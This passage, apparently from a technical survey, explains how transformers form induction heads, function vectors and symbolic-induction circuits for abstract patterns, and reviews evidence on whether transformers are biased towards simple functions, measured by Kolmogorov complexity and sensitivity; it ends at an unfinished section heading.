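A circuit's initial strength seems to only partly explain whether it wins. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own matching step started strong. But the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a strong start for both its own matching step and the other circuit's, which is odd if the two are rivals.

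The proposed explanation is that the circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the circuit in layers 1 and 3 share a previous-token step in layer 1, so each partly helps the other form. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses the same layers differently and interferes with both. Strengthening it at the start can therefore hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which helps the one in layers 1 and 2. This explanation fits the training curves, but it was devised after the fact for one small model, and nobody has a simple rule for predicting which circuit will dominate from a large model's starting weights.

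In large models, the heads that first perform induction may not keep doing so. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three language models of about a billion parameters. Most of the heads that performed induction at the end of training had formed within roughly the first 1% of it, but other heads had also performed induction during training, and some of the dominant ones later lost the pattern. The models' ability to do induction was much more stable than the set of heads responsible for it.

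### Predicting the date in real text

Most of these results come from tasks designed to reward induction. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, instead trained models on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size $B$, the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size $C$, the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of updates before induction heads began to emerge was approximately

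$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Larger batches and longer contexts both reduce the number of updates, but by less than they increase the amount of text in each one. So induction heads arrive after fewer updates and more tokens:

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
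| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

This may be why earlier reports disagreed so much about the date, with some putting it as early as 64 million tokens.

Model size made no detectable difference across 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Six of them, the Pythia models, allow a clean comparison because they differed a hundredfold in size but shared the batch and context size in the last row of the table. Because those two settings didn't vary, nobody has checked the equation's exponents on the larger models.

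The 0.986 correlation between predicted and observed tokens somewhat overstates the equation's accuracy, because the number of tokens is $U \times B \times C$ and so contains both predictors by definition. Predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit is a better test, and there the equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. When the researchers refitted it on six configurations with three random starts each, the exponents averaged 0.47 and 0.59, so their exact values are uncertain. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* gives a conflicting date for induction in the billion-parameter Pythia model, about 6 billion tokens. That study used only ten widely spaced checkpoints, which could explain some of the difference.

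Aoyama and colleagues measured two properties of text to find out what it must contain for induction heads to form. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

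They then generated text from English word-pair statistics while controlling both properties, and trained 60 models on it. Induction heads formed only above a boundary, which is roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

If 10% of tokens are repeats, induction heads need those tokens to have the same successor as before about 37% of the time in order to form. If 90% are repeats, 16% is enough. Reliability (how often the successor is the same) matters more than frequency (the share of tokens that are repeats). Heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although the two settings contain the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense because the circuit predicts the earlier successor, and a token that keeps returning with new successors mostly trains the model not to copy.

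However, repetition alone was not enough. In some artificial languages, the next token depended on the current one only through the repeats the researchers imposed. No head in models trained on these languages learned the matching pattern, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. This is surprising, because copying would have improved the models' predictions. The researchers suggest that a model may not learn to use earlier tokens if the current token is otherwise uninformative, but some of their other measures did show partial induction in these cases. Word categories and a skewed vocabulary, both typical of natural language, made a difference only near the boundary.

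### What the architecture and the data each decide

These results suggest that the transformer architecture makes induction heads possible, but whether and when a model learns them depends on the statistics of its training data.

The architectural half is fairly secure. One-layer transformers don't form the circuit, at least at ordinary widths. Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, on the data that had worked for transformers. With the same number of parameters, they failed to learn in context. (This covers the classic recurrent networks, not newer designs such as Mamba.)

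Whether an ordinary transformer develops induction behaviour evidently depends on its training data and loss as well as on what its architecture allows. The same two-layer transformer forms induction heads on longer passages of English but not with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where repeated pairs are very rare. The best evidence at a larger scale comes from *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). In models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, masking part of the training loss so that copying went unrewarded suppressed induction behaviour throughout training.

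The proofs support a narrower claim. The 2025 proof starts from weights of exactly zero and averages over all possible data at every step. Its successor allows other starting points, but only within the 28-dimensional space. Musat and colleagues prove that a model in that space stays there. Their own model moved towards the space from ordinary random weights, but they don't prove that such a model will. They also fix in advance how each head writes its output, and they assume that memorized pairs are interchangeable, so that swapping "salt" and "pepper" for "Alan" and "Turing" everywhere would leave the data equally likely. English doesn't have this symmetry. Because the symmetry is needed to reduce a huge number of weights to 28 numbers, the theory is best read as an account of tasks that depend on how tokens relate to one another rather than on which tokens they are.

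Results from a simplified task don't always carry over to language, and context length is an example. In the minimal task, a longer list delays the circuit by an amount that grows with the square of the length, whereas in English text the circuit forms earlier with a longer context, at least in number of updates. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but also puts more distractors between a token and its match. The minimal task isolates the effect of distractors, while the other two effects seem to dominate in ordinary training. Aoyama and colleagues also saw hints that the delay returns at very long contexts, but couldn't establish the cause.

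When induction heads form depends on the training procedure as well as on data statistics. The procedure includes choices engineers make, such as the batch size and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In a simpler attention task, Zucchet and colleagues found that replacing Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, with plain gradient descent made the ability emerge much later.

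Induction heads may also be an unusually simple case, since the model always performs the same task of finding the match and copying what came next. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) extended the copying task so that the model had to infer from examples which task to perform. The model learned this in several phases instead of one jump, and a different circuit emerged in each phase.

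## From copying tokens to following abstract rules

A model cannot complete "lamp river lamp, copper seven copper, pillow engine" or "hot cold, early late, tall" by literal matching. It has to carry over which position to repeat in the first sequence and how the two words of a pair are related in the second. In 2023 two groups of researchers found that a single vector inside the model can carry much of this kind of information.

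### Function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model condenses the examples in a prompt into a description of the task that doesn't depend on the query. They used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". They first ran the model on the examples with a dummy query, "Plum", and recorded the residual stream vector at the last arrow after a middle layer. Then they ran it on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the residual stream at the arrow with the recorded vector. Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of their few-shot accuracy, while without the vector they reached only 10–20%.

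The vector can also override the examples. In one test, the examples gave the last item of a list as the answer, and the model normally got this right 95% of the time. When the researchers inserted the vector for "first item", the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this task information to particular attention heads. A function vector is an internal activation that encodes which task the prompt's examples illustrate, and they built theirs in four steps:

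1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task, such as antonyms. Record each head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "late". The model can no longer work out the task from the pairs.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
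4. Repeat this for every head and average the results over prompts and tasks. Take the heads with the highest scores and add up their average outputs for the task.

The rise in step 3 is the head's function-vector score:

$$S(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; h \leftarrow \bar{h}_t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\bar{h}_t$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues used the top ten of 448 heads. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers had a large effect, here averaged over six tasks:

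| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test included only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After a phrase like 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the opposite of x 55% of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5% without it.

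The vector has little effect in late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers above it rather than containing the answer. This would explain how a model gets to "short", with the examples determining the task and the model's weights supplying the antonym.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and two other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that the effects varied substantially. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that injecting function vectors failed to get Gemma 3 models to perform tasks without examples. Such a failure is weak evidence against the mechanism, though, because the model may encode the task in a form that the method misses.

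### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Function-vector heads and induction heads are mostly different heads. Yin and Steinhardt gave every head in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, both a function-vector score and an induction score based on repeated random tokens. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly deeper layers.

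But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads scored about as high for function vectors. So when Yin and Steinhardt ablated one kind of head, they left the top heads of the other kind intact.

With this precaution, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. The gap between induction and function-vector heads widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either type had a similar effect.

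Crosbie and Shutova's large drop in accuracy after ablating induction heads may therefore come partly from heads that do both jobs. (Their task, recognising repeated letter patterns, also suits literal matching better than antonyms do.)

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Their score measures how much a head improves few-shot answers, so it isn't surprising that few-shot answers get worse without them. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others, but the function-vector score still seems designed for something closer to the test than the induction score was.

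The reversed ranking on the token-loss difference weakens with scale. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) suggests why the two measures disagree. It compares an ordinary model with one that gains layers during training and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy. When the researchers measured predictions at each position in a text, the damage from ablating function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens. The damage from ablating induction heads kept growing, and in the two modified models it eventually became larger. This fits the reversal, because help that is equal at every position doesn't affect the token-loss difference.

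A head that carries task information can also push a model away from the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models pairs of digits labelled by a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is above 7, otherwise B". Some of the heads most sensitive to the example labels pushed towards the correct label, while others, which Wang calls cancellers, pushed away from it. Setting the cancellers' output to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family.

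In one combination, removing either group shifted the model's average preference for the correct label, but removing both left it almost unchanged. An ablation with no overall effect can therefore involve two large effects that cancel out. However, the model in that case could barely do the task, with 54.6% accuracy on a choice between two labels, so cancellers may matter less where a model is competent. Cancellers are also task-specific, since one group of them supported correct answers when Wang switched to antonyms.

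### Heads that change function during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads during training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

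They offer two conjectures. The first is that induction is a stepping stone, which the model partly abandons once it has a better mechanism. This fits the order of events, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is now divided between the two. If so, function-vector heads without much induction behaviour should be less important, yet ablating them does substantial damage.

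Strong induction heads are probably not a prerequisite for function-vector heads, even if models often develop induction heads first in ordinary training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* trained a model with a method that suppressed induction by not rewarding copying. The model still developed function-vector heads, and they still mattered for tasks that require more than copying.

Function-vector heads also can't explain the whole rise in few-shot accuracy, because accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads were strong. Early in training, the model may get some answers right by cruder means.

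### Three stages for completing ABA

Function vectors show that a model can encode a task, but leave open how it gets from a few examples to the encoding. Yang and colleagues propose an answer for Llama3-70B on the ABA and ABB prompts. They divide the work among three groups of heads. With the prompt "lamp river lamp, copper seven copper, pillow engine", it goes as follows:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the words within each example. At the second "lamp", such a head attends to the first "lamp", because the two match. It copies that word's position in the example and leaves out its identity. The stream now holds a record that this word plays role A, the role of the first word. In an ABB example the match would be with the second word, and the record would be B.
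2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last word of each earlier example and copy the role recorded there. Both examples ended in A, so the prediction is A.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, use the predicted role to find a word. They attend to the word that plays role A in the unfinished line, "pillow", and copy it.

Like ordinary induction, the middle stage predicts the next item from what came at the same point before. But it predicts a role, which can be the same in every example even when the examples share no words.

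### Separating the role from the word

It is hard to show that a model uses such a scheme, because a head active at the right moment might be carrying either the word "pillow" or the role A. Yang and colleagues separated these possibilities by patching, which means running the model on one prompt while replacing part of its activity with activity from another. The separation depends on the choice of prompts.

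In the first pair, the original prompt is the ABA one above. The other uses the same words in an ABB pattern, "river lamp lamp, seven copper copper, engine pillow". The correct answer to both is "pillow", and the corresponding examples end in the same words, but ABA repeats the first word and ABB repeats the second. If a patched head carries a word, the answer should stay "pillow". If it carries the role of the word to repeat, the model should now repeat the second word of "pillow engine" and answer "engine". Because "engine" is wrong for both prompts, a head can't cause that change by copying the other prompt's answer.

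In the second pair, both prompts follow ABA, but the last line of the other prompt is "engine pillow". The rule is the same and the correct answers differ, so the predictions reverse:

| What differs between the prompts | Answer if the head carries a role | Answer if the head carries a word |
|---|---|---|
| Roles differ, correct answer is the same | engine | pillow |
| Roles are the same, correct answer differs | pillow | engine |

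The score for a head is the change in the model's preference for "engine":

$$s = (\ell^{*}_{\text{engine}} - \ell^{*}_{\text{pillow}}) - (\ell_{\text{engine}} - \ell_{\text{pillow}})$$

where $\ell$ is the raw score that the model gives a word before the softmax, and the asterisk marks scores after patching. If "engine" was 3 points behind and ends up 1 point ahead, $s$ is 4.

The results matched the proposed order. Patching roles had an effect in early layers at the last word of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Patching words had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. In each case, a fairly small number of heads accounted for the effect, and these heads mostly attended to the positions expected under the scheme.

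Yang and colleagues then ablated the heads in each group, starting with the highest scores. For all three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they ablated low-scoring heads from the same layers, or random heads, they had to ablate almost all of the model's roughly 5,000 heads to get the same result. Together with the patching results, this is strong evidence that the model depends on these heads for this task.

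The symbolic induction heads were largely the same as the function-vector heads. Across all heads, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.86 with the function-vector score and only 0.11 with the ordinary induction score. So for ABA, a function vector roughly represents the predicted role. When function-vector scores were measured at the last word of each example instead of the end of the prompt, they correlated with symbol abstraction scores, at 0.47. This suggests that abstraction heads represent individual examples and symbolic induction heads combine those representations. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports a similar sequence in Gemma-2 2B, in which early layers represent each example using information from the preceding ones and later layers combine the results. The first step matters more for some tasks than for others, and it may matter more when the examples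 are ambiguous.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples. The circuit was already working when accuracy was still low, and the contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. With no examples to indicate the rule, accuracy was 1%. Patching in activity from runs with a different number of examples raised it to 56%. Injecting a function vector raised it to as much as 86%, but only if the retrieval stage was intact. The examples therefore seem to supply input to a circuit that the model learned in training.

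### Is this symbol processing?

For decades, critics of neural networks have argued that human-like abstraction needs built-in machinery for symbols. Yang and colleagues argue that language models have developed such machinery through training. Their case has roughly these steps:

1. The words are random, so they contain no clue to the answer. A model that completes the patterns reliably must be using the relations between the words.
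2. Symbol processing has two key properties. A variable has the same representation whatever fills it (invariance), and the system uses the variable to look up content stored elsewhere (indirection).
3. Abstraction and symbolic induction heads represent roles invariantly.
4. Retrieval heads use those roles to look up words.
5. The model can't do the task without these heads.
6. So it does the task by a form of symbol processing.

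They also conclude more broadly that reasoning in language models depends on mechanisms of this kind. This assumes that completing ABA patterns is representative of reasoning, which is the weakest point in the argument, because repeating one of two words is a very small part of what people mean by reasoning.

Yang and colleagues partly answer this by testing 12 more models and two more kinds of task. Every model in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families was nearly perfect on ABA and ABB when given ten examples, and had all three groups of heads. GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of abstraction heads. The same stages appeared in letter-string analogies, where the rule is to move forwards or backwards in the alphabet, and in verbal analogies with synonyms or antonyms. But the tasks did not always use the same heads. Head scores for ABA and letter strings were moderately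 to highly correlated, while correlations involving verbal analogies were lower or even negative. The stages may describe a strategy that different heads carry out for different tasks, rather than a single mechanism for following rules in general.

ABA and ABB also involve only one relation, sameness, which especially suits attention because attention scores a match by how closely two vectors align. The letter strings and verbal analogies go beyond sameness, and so does *In-Context Algebra* (2025). It trained transformers on arithmetic-like facts about symbols whose meanings changed from sequence to sequence. Besides literal copying, the models learned to use the fact that the order of two symbols sometimes doesn't matter, and to recognise a symbol that acts like zero in addition. These are still small formal tasks, but a model can't do them just by checking which words match.

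Invariance, the third step, holds only approximately, since the outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contained traces of the specific words. Yang and colleagues argue that part of each output is nevertheless abstract. They trained a simple classifier to tell ABA from ABB using these outputs, and it was more than 98% accurate on prompts with entirely different words. This shows that the outputs contain information about the abstract pattern, but not that later layers use it in this form. The patching can't settle the matter alone, because its paired prompts share all their words. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, a companion abstract by Wessel, reports that patches to the symbolic induction stage also work between prompts with no tokens in common.

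However, evidence from concepts such as "antonym" is a good reason not to assume that every function vector is a symbol. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson searched separately for the heads that most affect a model's answers and the heads that represent a concept most consistently. The two searches found different heads in similar layers. Models may therefore form quite abstract representations of a concept without relying on them much for the answer.

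Calling these representations "symbols" is also open to question. A skeptic could say that role A just means "first slot", and that the model only switches between copying the first word and copying the second. Yang and colleagues' measurements give this some support, since the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads mostly encoded position within an example. A pointer to a slot still meets their definition of a symbol, because it is invariant and refers to content elsewhere. But many people who argue about symbols also expect them to combine freely, so that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", and completing ABA doesn't test this.

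Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, accept that modern networks combine ideas and generalise in ways once thought to need symbols. But they conclude that people's ability to do the same is therefore no longer good evidence that human minds work with symbols. In their view, systems such as logic and grammar describe the problems that minds and networks solve, and the network's internal process approximates a solution. They expect the truth to lie between networks that implement symbols and networks that have nothing like them. Taylor Webb co-wrote both papers, and their positions are compatible if an approximate symbol still counts as a symbol. The remaining questions are what counts as a symbol and how good the approximation is on harder tasks.

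### The same rule without the same circuit

Li and Webb trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on one complete example followed by two words of a new one. Three first-layer heads behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but there were no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the model kept the two new words in separate parts of the residual stream and, depending on the rule, rotated them so that the output layer would read the right one. The full three-stage circuit is therefore only one possible solution, even for this simple pattern. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads form only when the rules are more varied and it is less certain which one applies.

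To measure how far a model relied on abstract roles, they computed the average difference between its activity on ABA and ABB prompts at the last word of the example. They then added this difference to the model's activity on new prompts, or subtracted it. The flip rate is how often this changed the model's answer to the one the other rule would give. An MLP with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, so a high rate shows that a network uses invariant information about roles, but not that it has the three-stage circuit.

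A model can also complete new prompts correctly with a low flip rate. With a vocabulary of 100 words, models trained on two rules had a flip rate of 5% when they first reached 95% accuracy, compared with 95% for models trained on ten rules. When training on two rules continued long past that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. This weakens the first step of the argument above for small vocabularies, where statistics about particular words can be enough for high accuracy.

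Li and Webb deliberately made such a shortcut available. In some training sets, half the words appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B, so a model could recognise an ABA example from the last word's role, without comparing that word with the first. These models were nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts, but their flip rate was close to zero, compared with 98% for models whose training words could take either role. When the researchers swapped the words' roles at test time, models with a 100-word vocabulary failed, but models with a much larger vocabulary still succeeded. Comparing the words and memorising their roles both fit the training data perfectly, so the data alone didn't determine which rule a model would learn.

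## Do transformers prefer simple functions?

A popular suggestion is that networks tend to learn the simplest rule when several fit the data, as several did for Li and Webb's models. Testing this requires a measure of simplicity.

The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal computer. Take two strings of 1,000 binary digits. The first is 01 repeated 500 times, which the 15 characters `print("01"*500)` produce in Python. The second records 1,000 coin flips and almost certainly has no pattern, so its shortest program has to contain the digits more or less as they stand. Nearly all strings are like the second one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound implying that at most one string in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20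 digits or more.

No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program gives an upper limit, but a shorter one may exist. Experimenters therefore use substitute measures, and their results depend heavily on which one they choose.

A simplicity prior is a weighting of hypotheses, before any data, that favours those with shorter descriptions. The standard version is

$$P(h) = \frac{2^{-K(h)}}{Z}$$

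where $K(h)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for hypothesis $h$, and $Z$ makes the weights add up to one. A rule that needs 10 more bits starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. Data then eliminate the rules that don't fit, and the survivors keep their relative weights. On the ABA prompt, "repeat the first word" would probably beat the alphabetical rule, because its program doesn't have to compare the words. (Whether such a prior justifies induction is a philosophical question, and researchers have also fitted versions of it to training runs.)

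A transformer could prefer simple functions at three points. Random weights might already produce mostly simple functions, training might reach simple functions before complex ones, and a trained model might favour simple hypotheses about its prompt. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes the bias of networks from the bias of in-context learning. It also proposes a training objective that explicitly rewards simplicity, which would be unnecessary if ordinary training already favoured simplicity enough.

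### Before any training

If most settings of a transformer's weights give simple functions, a random search through those settings will probably find a simple function that fits the data before a complex one. Training isn't a random search, but *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that, among the functions that fit the data, training reaches each one about as often as random sampling would.

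Goldblum and colleagues generated a million strings of ten binary digits, each from an untrained copy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with fresh random weights. They measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. Simple strings were exponentially more likely than complex ones.

For strings of 100 digits, they compared average complexity:

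| Source of strings | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

With 100,000 strings from each source, the gap between the untrained networks and coin flips is clearly not due to chance, but it is less than half a percent. A source would produce a gap this size if one string in 270 were all zeros or all ones and the rest were patternless. The gap between trained models and coin flips is a hundred times as large. On this measure, nearly all of GPT-2's preference for repetitive strings comes from training on text.

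The bias in untrained networks also depends on their architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave small MLPs random weights and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in several ways, including how well their outputs compress. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, virtually every network computed a simple function, whatever its depth or weight size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation (the rescaling step in a transformer) removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections strongly favoured simple functions, while multiplying internal values together, as attention does, favoured more complex ones.

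The same choices mattered in GPT-2. Teney and colleagues had untrained networks generate 100 tokens each, always picking the most probable one, and averaged the complexity of 1,000 sequences per design. Output was more complex with tanh and sine activations than with GPT-2's usual activation, and less complex with ReLU. So a simplicity bias isn't inherent to neural networks, and researchers seem to have arrived at it by keeping the components that worked.

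### Sensitivity, a different kind of simplicity

Bhattamishra and colleagues measured simplicity by sensitivity, which is how easily a small change in the input changes the output. For a function $f$ that gives a yes-or-no answer for each string of bits,

$$S(f) = \Pr\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right]$$

where $x$ is a random string and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the same string with one randomly chosen bit flipped. This measure can rank functions very differently from program length:

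| Function of 40 bits | Shortest program | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The first bit | very short | 0.025 |
| Parity of 4 particular bits | short | 0.1 |
| Majority: are there more ones than zeros? | very short | 0.125 |
| A random table of answers | enormous | about 0.5 |
| Parity of all 40 bits | very short | 1 |

Parity is whether the number of ones is even, so flipping any relevant bit changes the answer. Restricting parity to four particular bits makes the program longer, because it must also specify which four (about 17 bits of information), but cuts the sensitivity to a tenth.

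In the 2022 experiments, transformers with weights drawn uniformly at random between −10 and 10 mostly had very low sensitivity on 20-bit strings. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, had higher sensitivity. With the usual starting weights, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. If all functions were equally likely, the sensitivities would have clustered around 0.5.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a related result, building on work by Hahn and Rofin from 2024. They considered strings for which no single flip changes the output. With probability 1, a transformer with random weights, vectors of length $D$ and $L$ layers has at least

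$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

such strings of length $N$, once $N$ is large enough. Parity has none, so random weights almost never produce it on long inputs. More surprisingly, the same goes for "return the first bit", since flipping that bit always changes the answer. Majority has exponentially many such strings, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. This bias goes beyond the fact that insensitive strings are common in general, because a random function has at least one only about 63% of the time.

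But the guarantee holds only for long enough inputs. For a transformer with 12 layers and vectors of length 768, the formula requires more strings than exist until the input is over 200 bits long, so the guarantee can't start before then and may start much later. In practice, Kövér and colleagues found that trained transformers reliably learned the first-bit function at moderate lengths. They also found that untrained transformers were even more skewed towards low sensitivity than the theorem predicts, and that the skew persisted after training.

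### What training finds

To see what training adds, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. The labels follow no rule, so how a network labels the remaining strings reflects its own bias. Both began with low-sensitivity functions and moved to more sensitive ones as they fitted more labels. Once they had fitted every label, the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

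The two parity tasks give a sharper test because program length predicts that the parity of all 40 bits is easier to learn, while sensitivity predicts that the parity of four particular bits is easier. The transformer results matched the prediction from sensitivity. With 30,000 training examples, transformers learned the four-bit version but struggled with full parity. They learned the four-bit version perfectly even when 5 to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs learned full parity easily, but on the four-bit version they memorised the training set and did little better than chance on new strings.

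This finding has limits. The researchers say that low sensitivity doesn't directly explain the success on four-bit parity. On sentiment classification, transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, and transformers and LSTMs did about equally well on variable-length versions of the sparse tasks. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) adds that average sensitivity doesn't fully explain why the outputs of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa depend on only a small part of their input, and proposes measuring how stable the output is under noise instead.

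Work on language and other sequences does support the idea that transformers learn easy patterns first. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites findings that deep transformers typically learn low-order interactions before higher-order ones, such as the effects of single tokens before those of combinations. The models trained on Markov chains likewise used single-token frequencies before pair frequencies. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that recognising a familiar phrase can lower a language model's loss before the model has learned any deeper feature of the text. Memorised word pairs similarly hinder the formation of induction heads.

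Easy patterns don't have to be the ones with the shortest programs, however. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, introduced a programming language that compiles into transformer weights, which let them compare two ways of computing parity:

- **Step by step.** The program moves along the string one position per layer and flips a stored bit whenever it meets a one. This takes 7 rules but nearly as many layers as the string has bits.
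- **All at once.** An attention head finds the total number of ones, and the next MLP block works out whether that number is even. This takes 31 rules but only one layer.

The one-layer program's 31 rules cover only the counts that occur in training, so it fails on strings with more ones. The step-by-step program can handle these strings if it has enough layers. Shaw and colleagues trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. All the transformers failed when there were more ones than in training, but they had some success on longer strings with fewer ones. They behaved like the program with more rules and fewer layers, even though a transformer that reuses its weights in every layer could in theory have learned the step-by-step program.

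The result was similar on a second task, SCAN, which requires turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. An ALTA program solves every case, but uses up to 512 layers on the longest ones. Trained transformers generalised poorly on the hard versions, and adding layers, up to 256 in each half of the model, didn't help.

This result is decent evidence that training favours computations with few sequential steps, at least when the only feedback is the final answer. It doesn't conclusively refute a preference for short programs, because the rule counts are specific to ALTA. In a language with a built-in remainder command, the one-layer parity program could be the shorter one.

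### When the usual bias hurts

A bias towards simple functions is a disadvantage when the correct function is complex. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for such cases by optimizing the activation function with two nested training loops. The inner loop trained a fresh network with the current activation function, and the outer loop adjusted that activation function to improve accuracy on held-out data.

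On image classification, the search gained very little over ReLU, and when it started from ReLU it found something close to GELU, a widely used activation. On 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder, one learned activation raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. Learned activations also helped on tables of mixed data, where small changes in the input can abruptly change the answer. The improvements generally came with more complex functions.

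Activations tuned to a group of tasks do better on those tasks, as expected. More informatively, tuning led to greater complexity on some tasks and left the standard activation nearly unchanged on others. The networks were small MLPs, so the results don't show how much a language model would gain from a different activation.

*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) found that transformers can settle on a function simpler than the true one when the input bits are noisy. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only for 111, and noise flips each bit a quarter of the time. Even when the model sees 111, the chance that the original was 111 is only 0.75³, or 42%. The best guess is therefore always "no", which is a simpler function than the true one. Across 3,200 random functions that depended on only a few bits, transformers tended to do worse when there was a larger gap in sensitivity between the true function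 and the best guess from noisy inputs. The architecture isn't the only cause, since the simpler function does predict better on noisy inputs, but a bias towards low sensitivity makes the true function harder to learn.

### Simple hypotheses in a prompt

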